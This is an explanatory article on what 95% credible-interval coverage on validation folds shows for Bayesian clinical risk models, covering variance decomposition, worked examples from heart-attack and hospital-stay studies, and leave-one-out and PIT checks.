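# Checking credible-interval coverage in clinical risk models: what 95% coverage on validation folds does and does not establish

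## Risk models, their intervals and the meaning of 95% coverage

A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's characteristics, such as age, blood pressure and medical history, to predict an outcome or its probability. General practitioners in the UK, for example, use QRISK3 to estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years and help decide whether to prescribe statins. Other models predict an amount, such as the number of days a patient will spend in hospital. Most models return a single number, but some add a range. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) show the output of CRASH, a model for people with traumatic brain injury, for a hypothetical 54-year-old. The estimated risk of death or severe disability within six months is 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.477 to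 0.693.

Developers who fit their models with Bayesian methods can give every prediction a credible interval, and they often check these intervals on held-out data. They calculate the percentage of 95% intervals that contain the held-out result and take a figure near 95% as a good sign. *Spatiotemporal disparity of breast cancer incidence in Iranian female populations*, a study that maps cancer rates by district, says that a model with good predictive validity would have 95% of held-out values inside its 95% credible intervals. The check is harder to interpret when the interval is for a patient's risk and the held-out result is whether the patient lived or died.

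A patient's true risk can be defined as the share of patients with the same recorded characteristics, in a stated population, who would have the outcome. If a model gives someone a 0.3 risk of dying within five years, Riley and colleagues suggest that a doctor might explain that about 30 out of 100 people with the same characteristics would die in that time. Nobody can observe this true risk for one patient. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that truly individual risks do not exist. Every person belongs to countless groups, and a model that records one more characteristic places the same person in a different group with a different risk.

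### From a prior and data to a posterior

Bayesian statistics describes an unknown quantity by a probability distribution. The analyst starts with a prior, which expresses what is plausible before seeing the data. The likelihood measures how well each possible value of the unknown accounts for the data, and multiplying the two gives the posterior:

$$p(\beta \mid D) \propto p(\beta)\, p(D \mid \beta)$$

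Here $\beta$ stands for the unknown quantities and $D$ for the data.

Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, drew 500 patients at random from GUSTO-I, a large trial of emergency treatments for heart attack. Of these, 27 died within 30 days. Suppose the only unknown is the overall death rate, and the analyst chooses the Beta(2,2) prior, a broad distribution centred on one half that *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) uses in a worked example. Updating adds the 27 deaths to the first number and the 473 survivors to the second, so the posterior is Beta(29,475). Its mean is 29/504, or 0.058, and 95% of its probability lies between about 0.039 and 0.079. This range is a 95% credible interval, which means that it contains the unknown rate with 95% probability under the model and the prior.

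A risk model has to give different risks to different patients, and for a yes-or-no outcome the usual tool is logistic regression. It multiplies each characteristic by a coefficient, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$\pi(x;\beta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x^{T}\beta}}$$

The sum $x^{T}\beta$ is the log-odds of the outcome. A sum of zero gives a risk of 0.5, and a sum of −3.13 gives 0.042. Sadatsafavi and Riley's model has seven predictor terms: age, the location of the heart attack (two terms), any previous heart attack, Killip class (a grade of heart failure from I to IV), systolic blood pressure and pulse. With the intercept, that makes eight unknown coefficients.

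The posterior now covers all eight coefficients together, and it seldom has a simple formula. Software therefore draws thousands of sets of coefficients from it using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). Each set gives a slightly different risk for the same patient. The average of those risks is the posterior mean, and removing the lowest and highest 2.5% leaves the patient's 95% credible interval.

### Sam

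Sadatsafavi and Riley use an example patient called Sam, who is 61 and has had an acute heart attack in the lower wall of the heart. Sam has no earlier heart attack on record, is in Killip class I, and has a pulse of 100 and a systolic blood pressure of 83. Their full Bayesian model estimates Sam's risk of death within 30 days at 0.042, with a 95% credible interval of 0.015 to 0.086. Among 1,000 patients like Sam, the model's best estimate is 42 deaths, and anything from 15 to 86 is plausible.

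The same formula and the same 500 patients can also give other answers:

| Fitting method | Plug-in risk | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.011–0.085 |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.013–0.091 |
| Log-F(2,2) prior | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.014–0.090 |
| Approximate Bayesian ridge | 0.044 | 0.048 | 0.019–0.099 |
| Frequentist ridge | 0.050 | none | none |
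| Full Bayesian ridge (MCMC) | none | 0.042 | 0.015–0.086 |

A plug-in risk comes from inserting the single best-fitting set of coefficients into the formula. The flat prior treats all values of a coefficient as equally plausible. The other methods pull the coefficients towards zero to guard against overfitting to 27 deaths, and the ridge methods estimate the strength of the pull from the data. Weaker predictor effects raise Sam's estimated risk by moving it closer to the average patient's risk of 27/500, or 0.054.

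Averaging also raises the risk estimate. Sam's interval in the full Bayesian model runs from −4.18 to −2.36 in log-odds, and the midpoint corresponds to a risk of 0.036. The upper end is 0.050 above that risk, while the lower end is only 0.021 below it, so the mean of the distribution is higher than its middle, at 0.042.

The highest estimate, 0.050, is 56% above the lowest, 0.032, and they fall on either side of 0.04, which Sadatsafavi and Riley consider a plausible treatment threshold. Every interval in the table contains both estimates, but each accounts only for uncertainty about the coefficients under one prior, not for uncertainty about which prior to use.

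More patients would narrow the intervals. Riley and colleagues used GUSTO-I to compare a model built on all 40,830 patients with one built on 500, and found the small-sample model far less stable. It gave one patient an estimated risk of 0.24 with an interval from about 0.08 to 0.58. In a Dutch cohort of 8,355 people with cardiovascular disease, *Estimating uncertainty when providing individual cardiovascular risk predictions* (2024) reports a median width of 5.3 percentage points for the 95% credible intervals around ten-year risks, though 17% of patients had intervals at least 10 points wide. According to the study, these widths reflect only sampling error, not bias in the predictions, so a narrow interval can still miss the true risk.

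### A range for the risk and a range for the outcome

A credible interval for Sam's risk concerns a group of similar patients. What happens to Sam is another matter, and a separate distribution describes it. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, define the posterior predictive distribution of a future observation $y^{*}$ by averaging over everything the posterior considers possible:

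$$p(y^{*} \mid D) = \int p(y^{*} \mid \beta)\, p(\beta \mid D)\, d\beta$$

A 95% posterior predictive interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior predictive distribution. It must account for both the outcome's own variation (aleatoric uncertainty) and uncertainty about the coefficients (epistemic uncertainty).

For a yes-or-no outcome, the integral reduces to the posterior mean, which gives Sam a 0.042 probability of dying and a 0.958 probability of surviving. The only possible values are 1 (dies) and 0 (survives), so "survives" alone is a 95% prediction because its probability exceeds 0.95. With a measured outcome, the two ranges are easier to compare because both are in the same units.

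Ward, Overton and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the infection severity and epidemiological characteristics of mpox in the UK*, estimated how long 155 mpox patients stayed in hospital. The mean stay was 7.07 days, with a 95% credible interval of 6.07 to 8.23. Individual stays varied far more, with a median of 4.03 days and one patient in twenty staying longer than about 23 days. Ward and colleagues fitted a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the stay follows a bell curve, with a centre of 1.39 and a standard deviation of 1.06. The middle 95% of stays then runs from $e^{1.39-1.96\times1.06}$ to $e^{1.39+1.96\times1.06}$, or from about half a day to 32 days. A full posterior predictive interval would be slightly wider, since this calculation treats the two fitted numbers as exact. Under the fitted distribution, only about 10% of patients have stays between 6.07 and 8.23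 days, even though that interval may be sound for the mean.

Nominal coverage is the share of intervals that should contain their target, such as 95%, and empirical coverage is the share that did. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction via Bayesian Uncertainty Weighting for Hierarchical Healthcare Data*, Amiri Shahbazi, Baheri and Azadeh-Fard (2026) predicted length of stay for 61,538 admissions to US hospitals and tested several kinds of 95% interval on held-out patients. Their Bayesian intervals were 0.75 days wide on average and contained 14.1% of the actual stays. Conformal prediction, which sets the width from errors on held-out data, gave intervals about 16 days wide that contained 95.0%.

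Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues conclude that Bayesian uncertainties cannot replace conformal calibration, but their results suggest a simpler explanation for at least the size of the coverage gap. The Bayesian model's predictions had a root-mean-square error of 6.4 days, while the standard deviation behind its intervals averaged 0.19 days. The paper describes that standard deviation as including variation between patients, but 0.19 days is too small to include it. Intervals this narrow look like ranges for the average stay of similar patients, and most were bound to miss individual patients' stays.

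### Belief and frequency

The 95% on Sam's interval expresses a degree of belief that Sam's true risk lies between 0.015 and 0.086. The data and the two ends of the interval are fixed, so the probability describes the risk, which is still unknown. Only someone who accepts the logistic formula, the seven predictor terms and the prior is committed to being 95% sure. Sadatsafavi and Riley prefer this reading because it gives the probability a patient would want to know, that "my personal risk" falls in the range.

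Coverage is a frequency, and a frequency needs repeated cases. It is the basis of the confidence interval in conventional (frequentist) statistics, where the unknown $\theta$ is fixed and the data vary. If investigators kept drawing new samples of 500 patients and computed an interval from each, at least 95% of the intervals would contain $\theta$. Side by side, with $a$ and $b$ for the ends of the interval, the two statements are:

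$$\text{credible: } P(a \le \theta \le b \mid D) = 0.95 \text{ for the data observed}$$

$$\text{confidence: } P(a(D) \le \theta \le b(D) \mid \theta) \ge 0.95 \text{ for every } \theta$$

A 95% posterior probability does not in general imply 95% coverage over repeated datasets, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* points out. The two must agree when a computer repeatedly draws $\theta$ from the prior, generates data from the model with that $\theta$, and computes the 95% credible interval. The posterior probability inside the interval is 0.95 for every dataset, so across all the datasets 95% of the intervals contain the $\theta$ that generated the data. This agreement is an average over the prior, and coverage for a particular $\theta$ can be higher or lower. It also requires the data to come from the model, and data from real patients do not. In very large samples, far larger than one with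 27 deaths, the prior's influence fades and credible and confidence intervals converge, again provided that the model is correct.

The reverse inference is no safer. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls the step from "95% of such intervals contain the true value" to "this interval contains it with 95% probability" the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy". The first statement describes a procedure before the data arrive. Similarly, a developer who finds 95% coverage among held-out patients has learned a rate for the whole group, and needs further assumptions to apply it to Sam.

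Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, give a good reason to test a statement of belief by counting. They find the Bayesian argument more persuasive in expert hands, but note that it usually requires a correct model, whereas frequency statements can be checked and so refuted. In their view the two approaches "answer different questions", and both answers are useful. A coverage check can expose a bad model, provided that it counts what the interval describes.

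### Held-out patients and new patients

The result of a count also depends on where the patients come from. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) defines internal validation as testing a model on the data used to develop it, or on data from the same source. A common form is k-fold cross-validation. The developer splits the patients into $k$ groups, or folds, fits a temporary model to all but one fold, tests it on the fold left out, and repeats until each fold has been left out once. With Sam's 500 patients and five folds, each temporary model would learn from 400 patients and be tested on the other 100, of whom five or six died.

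External validation uses a different sample. A sample from a similar setting tests whether the performance is reproducible, while one from another hospital, country or period tests whether the model works outside the setting where it was developed. The Iranian mapping study reports "external predictive validity", but by this definition its check was internal, because it used a withheld tenth of the study's own data. Collins and colleagues also object to calling any model "validated" because someone has run a validation study, since performance varies from place to place and over time.

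A figure of 95% coverage on validation folds can be interpreted only if we know what the intervals were checked against, which patients the coverage was averaged over, and which population they came from. The developer may have counted how often the intervals contained risks, averages or outcomes. The figure may also combine patients whose intervals have very different coverage. It describes patients from the development data, but the next patient may come from a hospital that contributed no data.

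## Two sources of uncertainty inside an interval

An interval for a patient's outcome must include both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, while an interval for a patient's risk, or for the average outcome of similar patients, needs to include only epistemic uncertainty. Splitting a prediction's variance into these two parts shows how wide each interval should be.

### Splitting the variance

Take a measured outcome, such as days in hospital, and write $\mu(\beta)$ for the mean stay that the model predicts for a given patient when its parameters are $\beta$. The posterior allows many values of $\beta$ and therefore many means, whose average is $\bar\mu$. The distance between a future outcome $y^{*}$ and $\bar\mu$ then has two pieces:

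$$y^{*}-\bar\mu = \big(y^{*}-\mu(\beta)\big) + \big(\mu(\beta)-\bar\mu\big)$$

The left bracket is the patient's departure from the mean for similar patients. The right bracket is the departure of that mean from the average of all the plausible means. Squaring both sides and averaging gives the variance. Squaring also produces a cross term, twice the product of the two brackets, but this averages to zero because, for any fixed $\beta$, outcomes above and below $\mu(\beta)$ cancel out. The result is the law of total variance:

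$$\text{Var}(y^{*}\mid D) = \underbrace{E\big[\text{Var}(y^{*}\mid\beta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}\big(\mu(\beta)\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The average and the variance on the right are taken over the posterior for $\beta$.

Suppose the posterior allows only two equally probable parameter settings. One gives a mean stay of 4 days and the other a mean of 6, and under both, individual stays vary around the mean with a standard deviation of 3 days. The aleatoric part of the variance is 9. The two means are each one day from their average of 5, so the epistemic part is 1. The total variance is 10, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.2 days. Finding out which setting is correct would reduce the standard deviation only to 3 days.

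The split between the two sources can be far more uneven in real studies. In the mpox study by Ward and colleagues, the credible interval for the mean stay, 6.07 to 8.23 days, implies a standard deviation of about 0.55 days, or a variance of 0.3. The lognormal distribution they fitted to individual stays has a variance of about 103. Uncertainty about the mean therefore makes up roughly 0.3% of the total variance.

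### Yes-or-no outcomes

For an outcome that either happens or does not, the mean is the risk $\pi$, and the variance for a known risk is $\pi(1-\pi)$. If $p$ is the posterior mean of the risk, the same law becomes

$$p(1-p) = E\big[\pi(1-\pi)\big] + \text{Var}(\pi)$$

The aleatoric part equals $p - E[\pi^2]$ and the epistemic part equals $E[\pi^2] - p^2$, so they add up to $p - p^2$.

With a mean risk of 0.3 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.1, the epistemic part of the outcome variance is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The aleatoric part is $0.3-(0.09+0.01) = 0.20$, and the total is 0.21. One posterior with this mean and standard deviation is Beta(6,14), which is about as informative as data on 20 similar patients, six of whom had the outcome. Its 95% credible interval is wide, from 0.13 to 0.51, but this uncertainty about the risk adds only 0.01 to the outcome variance.

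Other posteriors with the same mean divide the 0.21 differently:

| Posterior for the risk | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Total | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| Mean 0.3, SD 0.01 | 0.2099 | 0.0001 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| Mean 0.3, SD 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| Either 0 (70% probability) or 1 (30%) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.3 |

The forecast for this patient is 30% in every row, because it depends only on the posterior mean. The rows differ in how certain that 30% is, and so in how far it might move if the developer collected more data.

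Sam's credible interval, from 0.015 to 0.086, corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.018 and a variance of 0.0003. The total variance in the forecast of Sam's survival is 0.042 × 0.958, or 0.040. The interval describes only the uncertainty about Sam's risk, which accounts for less than 1% of that total.

### What more patients change

The overall death rate among the 500 heart attack patients illustrates how the epistemic share of the total variance shrinks as the development sample grows. For a Beta($a,b$) distribution, this share is exactly $1/(a+b+1)$. It is one fifth under the Beta(2,2) prior and 1/505, or 0.2%, under the Beta(29,475) posterior after 500 patients. With ten times as many patients, it would be about 0.02%.

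In a model with several coefficients the arithmetic is more complicated, but in large samples the epistemic variance is still roughly inversely proportional to the number of patients. The width of a credible interval depends on the square root of the variance, so halving the width of Sam's interval would take about four times as many patients, or 2,000 instead of 500. As the sample grows, the aleatoric variance approaches the value of $\pi(1-\pi)$ at the risk the model converges to, rather than zero.

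That value may be higher than the current estimate. For the unsure 30% forecast, if unlimited data revealed the risk to be 0.5, the variance of the outcome would be 0.25, more than the 0.21 at the start. If the risk turned out to be 0.1, the variance would be 0.09. Averaged over the posterior, the variance after learning the risk is 0.20. The epistemic 0.01 is therefore the expected reduction, and the forecast for a particular patient can become less certain. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that, with a finite sample, the two terms only estimate how much uncertainty unlimited data would leave and how much it would remove. The paper found that these estimates could be poor in small samples, even in very simple models for which the exact answer could be calculated.

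A model that starts out overconfident can also become less certain overall as it gets more data. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), a theoretical paper on measures of uncertainty, includes a simulation with known true probabilities. Neural networks trained on small samples gave predictions too close to 0 or 1. As the sample grew, their predictions moved closer to the true probabilities and their uncertainty rose to the correct level.

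### The same split in entropy

Machine-learning papers often measure uncertainty about yes-or-no outcomes by entropy instead of variance. For an outcome with probability $p$,

$$H(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, 0.693, at $p=0.5$. These values are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Entropy splits in the same way as variance:

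$$H(y^{*}\mid D) = \underbrace{E\big[H(y^{*}\mid\beta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y^{*};\beta\mid D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term is the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters, which is the average amount by which learning $\beta$ would reduce the entropy of the outcome. It is also the average amount that observing the outcome would reveal about $\beta$, which is why *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the expected information gain from an experiment.

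For the Beta(6,14) posterior, the total of 0.611 nats consists of 0.587 aleatoric and 0.024 epistemic. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* gives an approximation that links the two versions:

$$I(y^{*};\beta\mid D) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(\pi)}{2p(1-p)}$$

Here it gives 0.01/0.42, which is also 0.024. The denominator shrinks as the risk approaches 0 or 1, so the same variance gives more mutual information at the extremes. For example, a risk spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85 has a mutual information of 0.030 nats. Moving the range to 0.3–0.7 reduces it to 0.027, although the variance stays the same.

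The choice of measure matters for low-risk patients such as Sam. Uncertainty about the coefficients makes up less than 1% of Sam's total uncertainty by variance but about 2% by entropy. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the decision and on how errors are penalized. Variance is appropriate when the penalty is the square of the error, and entropy when the stated probability is scored logarithmically. The percentage of a prediction's uncertainty that is epistemic therefore means little unless the developer names the measure.

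### The hospital-stay study

In the study of hospital stays by Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues, the Bayesian 95% intervals contained only 14.1% of actual stays, which shows what can happen when an interval omits one of the two sources of uncertainty. The admissions came from a 2019 national sample covering 3,793 US hospitals in four regions. The median stay was 3 days and the mean was 4.9, with a standard deviation of 7.1 days because a few patients stayed very long. The researchers started with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. One forest predicted the stay from the patient's characteristics, a second added a correction for the hospital, and a third added one for the region.

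A Bayesian model then placed a distribution around that prediction, $\hat f_i$:

$$y_i \sim N(\mu_i,\sigma^2), \qquad \mu_i = \beta_0+\beta_1\hat f_i+\alpha_{h}+\gamma_{r}$$

The terms $\alpha_h$ and $\gamma_r$ are the hospital and regional effects that the forests missed, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance between patients. In each of five cross-validation rounds, the researchers used 64% of the admissions to fit the models, 16% to set the conformal interval widths and the remaining 20% for testing.

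In this model, $\sigma^2$ is the aleatoric part and the posterior variance of $\mu_i$ is the epistemic part. A 95% interval for a patient's stay needs both. The reported standard deviation averaged 0.19 days, and the width of the intervals follows from it directly:

$$2\times1.96\times0.19 \approx 0.75 \text{ days}$$

Including the typical prediction error of about 6 days gives a very different interval:

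$$2\times1.96\times\sqrt{0.19^2+6^2} \approx 23.5 \text{ days}$$

The most likely explanation is that the intervals included the variance of $\mu_i$ but left out $\sigma^2$, although the paper's stated model includes it. This is an inference from the reported numbers, and the variance breakdown supports it. Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues attribute 46.7% of the total variance of 50.6 to patient-level factors. That share is a variance of 23.6, or a standard deviation of 4.9 days, which alone would make a 95% interval about 19 days wide. Raising the nominal level from 95% to 99% could not make up for the missing variance, and coverage rose only to 22.1%.

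Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues interpret the result differently. They base their case for conformal calibration on the claim that "well-calibrated Bayesian uncertainties alone severely under-cover", but the 14.1% appears to come from uncertainties that were not well calibrated. Adjusting the Bayesian standard deviations to match the errors raised their average from 0.19 to 2.71 days, which would give intervals about 10.6 days wide. The reported width of 0.75 days instead matches the average before adjustment, which the researchers describe as severely miscalibrated.

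Their case still has some merit. Conformal intervals about 16 days wide were enough for 95% coverage, so the 23.5-day Bayesian intervals would probably have contained more than 95% of stays. The Bayesian model's bell curve describes hospital stays poorly, because most are short and a few are very long. Restoring the missing variance would have fixed the severe undercoverage but probably left the intervals too wide.

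The researchers also tested a hybrid method, which scales each patient's conformal interval by the Bayesian standard deviation. It achieved 94.3% coverage with an average width of 16.0 days. They then sorted patients into fifths by Bayesian uncertainty. In the most uncertain fifth, coverage was 81.7% for the conformal intervals and 90.9% for the hybrid ones. In the other four fifths, it was 96.2–99.7% for the conformal intervals and 93.9–97.1% for the hybrid ones. The Bayesian standard deviations were far too small to serve as interval widths, but they helped identify patients whose stays were hard to predict.

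The paper reports 14.1% overall coverage for the Bayesian intervals, but between 37.9% and 40.6% in each of the four regions. No average of the regional figures can be 14.1%, so at least one of the calculations must have differed from the others. All of these figures are far below 95%.

### Where one kind of uncertainty ends

The hospital-stay calculation is used to determine which variances went into the interval for a fixed model. Whether a source of uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model.

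If 100 patients have the same recorded characteristics and a true risk of 0.3, the variance of the outcome is 0.21. A blood test might then divide them into two equal groups with risks of 0.1 and 0.5. The variances within the groups are 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17, so the test has removed 0.04 of what looked like pure chance. But the developer now has to estimate two risks from 50 patients each instead of one risk from 100, so the average variance of the estimates rises from about 0.0021 to 0.0034. In their widely used survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) say more generally that adding features tends to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, and they conclude that neither is an absolute notion.

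Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that someone who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict a toss better than chance, although people usually treat the result as random. In clinical prediction, another test, a better scan or a longer medical history could similarly improve the prediction. The aleatoric part of Sam's risk is the uncertainty that remains after accounting for the model's seven predictor terms, so it would change with a different set of predictors.

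A model's uncertainty depends on its formula as well as its predictors. The simulation in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* included a logistic regression that could draw only a straight boundary between likely and unlikely outcomes, but the true boundary was curved. Even with unlimited data, the best version of this model was more uncertain than it should have been. A developer who defined aleatoric uncertainty as whatever more data cannot remove would have wrongly attributed this excess to chance. Small neural networks had the same excess, which disappeared when the researchers made them larger. With only 200 training examples, however, the largest networks became overconfident.

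Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, show how such errors can be mistaken for noise. They trained a group of neural networks on artificial data in which one region had almost no noise but a curve that was hard to learn. The networks all missed the curve in a similar way, so they disagreed little and the estimated epistemic uncertainty was small. Their error was counted as noise instead, which made the noise estimate far too high. The same could happen in a clinical model that assumed a straight-line relationship between blood pressure and risk when both very low and very high readings were dangerous.

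### Conflicting definitions

Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty means, even when the model is fixed. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, give the example of a model that has narrowed a risk down to either 0 or 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then near its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, but near its minimum if it means the number of models that remain plausible, because only two are left. A third definition depends on how much training data lies near the patient, which the example does not specify.

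Mutual information is highest when the risks that are plausible under the posterior disagree most. It reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats when the posterior puts half its probability on a risk of 0 and half on a risk of 1. A posterior spread evenly over every risk from 0 to 1 gives only 0.19 nats. This ranking will seem backwards to anyone who thinks of the even spread as complete ignorance.

Bickford Smith and colleagues attribute the disagreements to having too few words. They say researchers have used "aleatoric" for the noise in the training data, the noise in the evaluation data, the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training, and the model's current estimate of that remaining uncertainty. "Epistemic" has had a similar range of meanings. These quantities can coincide in special cases but generally differ. Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend replacing the two labels with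 measures tied to a particular decision.

The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a benchmark of image classifiers in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so each estimate added little information to the other. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, found a similar link in a set of five networks trained on photographs of objects and animals. When they added pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher for these pictures. They argue for a separate category, domain uncertainty, for doubt about whether a case belongs to the population the model was trained on.

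These experiments used large neural networks, whose posteriors researchers can only approximate crudely. A logistic regression with eight coefficients avoids much of that difficulty, but the two sources of uncertainty are still linked. For small errors, the standard deviation of the risk is roughly $\pi(1-\pi)$ times the standard deviation of the log-odds. If two patients' log-odds are equally uncertain, the patient whose risk is nearer 0.5 will therefore have the wider credible interval. That patient's outcome is also harder to predict because it depends more on chance.

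### Using the split in practice

Sale and colleagues defend the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in a 2026 paper described in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*. They accept that the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one setting and epistemic in another, but argue that the distinction is sound once the researcher has stated what may change, such as the amount of data, the features or the type of model. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* similarly says that anyone who calls uncertainty "reducible" should name the resource that would reduce it. More of the same data is only one such resource, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some epistemic uncertainty remains however much of that data is collected.

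This qualified version is enough for checking intervals. The variance split is an identity, so it holds for any model and posterior with finite variances, whatever the terms are called. Despite their criticism, Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the names as long as authors define them and explain what the estimates are for. In the hospital-stay study, that would have meant reporting about ±0.4 days for the average stay of similar patients, given the model, and about ±12 days for the stay of one patient. Readers would then have known to compare actual stays with the second interval.

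Jiménez and colleagues add that users in high-stakes settings should treat an estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound and check for bias separately, using held-out data or expert knowledge. Sam's interval, for example, does not include uncertainty about the choice of prior or the logistic formula. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that a model's own uncertainty is not a reliable guide to whether to trust the model, and that the evidence has to come from outside it.

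## How coverage is measured on validation folds

Held-out outcomes can provide some of that outside evidence. The check is simplest for a measured outcome, such as length of hospital stay. Suppose a developer has records for 500 patients and wants to use five folds to test 95% posterior predictive intervals for length of stay.

### The fold-by-fold procedure

1. Divide the patients at random into five folds of 100.
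2. Set one fold aside and repeat every step of model building on the other 400 patients, including the choice of predictors and the estimate of the noise variance.
3. Draw a large number of parameter sets, say 4,000, from the resulting posterior.
4. For each held-out patient and each parameter set, calculate the mean stay, then draw one simulated stay around that mean using the model's noise.
5. Sort the patient's 4,000 simulated stays. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, roughly the 100th and 3,900th values, are the ends of the interval.
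6. Record a hit if the actual stay lies inside the interval and a miss if it does not.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for the other four folds and average the hits over all 500 patients.

In symbols, the measured coverage is

$$\hat C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{l_i \le y_i \le u_i\}$$

where $y_i$ is patient $i$'s actual stay, $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the ends of the interval from the model that never saw patient $i$, and the bold 1 equals one for a hit and zero for a miss.

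A developer who skips the noise in step 4 gets a range for the mean stay instead of for individual stays. This omission is the most likely reason for the 14.1% coverage in the hospital-stay study. The number of draws in step 3 also matters. Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues kept 500 draws from each fit, which leaves only 12 or 13 simulated stays beyond each end of a 95% interval, so percentiles taken from them would be noisy. With 4,000 draws, about 100 simulated stays lie beyond each end.

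The procedure tests only the temporary models. The developer then fits the final model to all 500 patients and has none left to test it on.

### Leaving out one patient at a time

Using as many folds as patients brings the temporary models closer to the final one, since each learns from 499 patients. This is leave-one-out cross-validation. Done literally, it takes 500 separate MCMC runs, but there is a shortcut. Removing patient $i$ from the data is the same as dividing the posterior by that patient's likelihood:

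$$p(\beta \mid D_{-i}) \propto \frac{p(\beta \mid D)}{p(y_i \mid \beta)}$$

The developer can fit the model once, keep the draws, and weight each draw by $1/p(y_i\mid\beta)$, a method called importance sampling. This gives less weight to draws that fit the patient's stay well, because the patient's own data helped make those draws plausible.

In the earlier example, the posterior has two equally probable settings, with mean stays of 4 and 6 days and a standard deviation of 3 days in each. One patient in the data stayed 11 days, which is about 3.8 times as likely under the 6-day setting. Removing that patient therefore changes the probabilities from 50:50 to about 79:21 in favour of the 4-day setting, and the predicted probability of a stay of 11 days or less rises from 0.971 to 0.982. The upper end of a 95% interval is the point where this probability reaches 0.975, so the 11-day stay falls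 inside the interval if the patient was used to fit the model and outside it if not.

The shortcut fails when one patient has too much influence on the posterior. Vehtari (2020), in *Cross-validation FAQ*, describes a version that smooths the largest weights and gives each patient a diagnostic value, $\hat k$. If $\hat k$ is above 0.7, the result is unreliable, and the developer can refit the model without that patient. High values often indicate outliers, the patients most likely to fall outside their intervals, so a coverage check should include them.

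### Where each outcome falls in its distribution

The 0.982 in this example is a probability integral transform (PIT), the probability the model assigned to a result no larger than the one that occurred.

$$u_i = P(y^{*} \le y_i \mid D_{-i})$$

The probability integral transform (PIT) value $u_i$ is the share of patient $i$'s simulated stays that are no longer than the actual stay. The 95% interval contains the actual stay when $u_i$ lies between 0.025 and 0.975, and coverage measures only how often this happens. A histogram of the PIT values shows how they are distributed across the whole range. If the predictive distributions are right, the values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each of ten bars contains about 50 of the 500 patients. Tall bars at both ends mean that the distributions are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means that they are too wide. A histogram that rises towards 1 means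 that stays tend to be longer than predicted.

A model can have the wrong shape entirely and still score about 95%. Suppose that stays follow the lognormal distribution that Ward and colleagues fitted to mpox patients, but the developer uses a bell curve with the same mean (7.0 days) and standard deviation (10.1 days). The 95% interval runs from −12.8 to 26.9 days. It contains 96.4% of stays, which a developer with 500 patients could easily accept as a good result, even though the lower end is impossible and every miss is a long stay. The PIT values show the problem at once:

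| PIT value | Share if the model were right | Share under the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25% | 0.2% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25% | 70.0% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25% | 17.7% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25% | 12.1% |

The two middle rows make up the 50% interval, which contains 87.7% of stays, so measuring coverage at several levels would also have exposed the error. Amiri Shahbazi and colleagues did this for their conformal intervals, which contained 80.0%, 90.0% and 99.1% of stays at nominal levels of 80%, 90% and 99%.

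Each patient's value must come from a model fitted without that patient. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, show that values from a model fitted to all the data are biased towards one half, because each patient's own result pulls the prediction towards it. Hospitals also often record stays in whole days, which makes the histogram lumpy. Developers usually correct this by picking $u_i$ at random between the probability of a shorter stay and the probability of a stay no longer than the actual one.

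A developer wants a flat histogram and intervals that are no wider than necessary. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose making predictive distributions as concentrated as possible while keeping them calibrated.

### Sampling error and clustered patients

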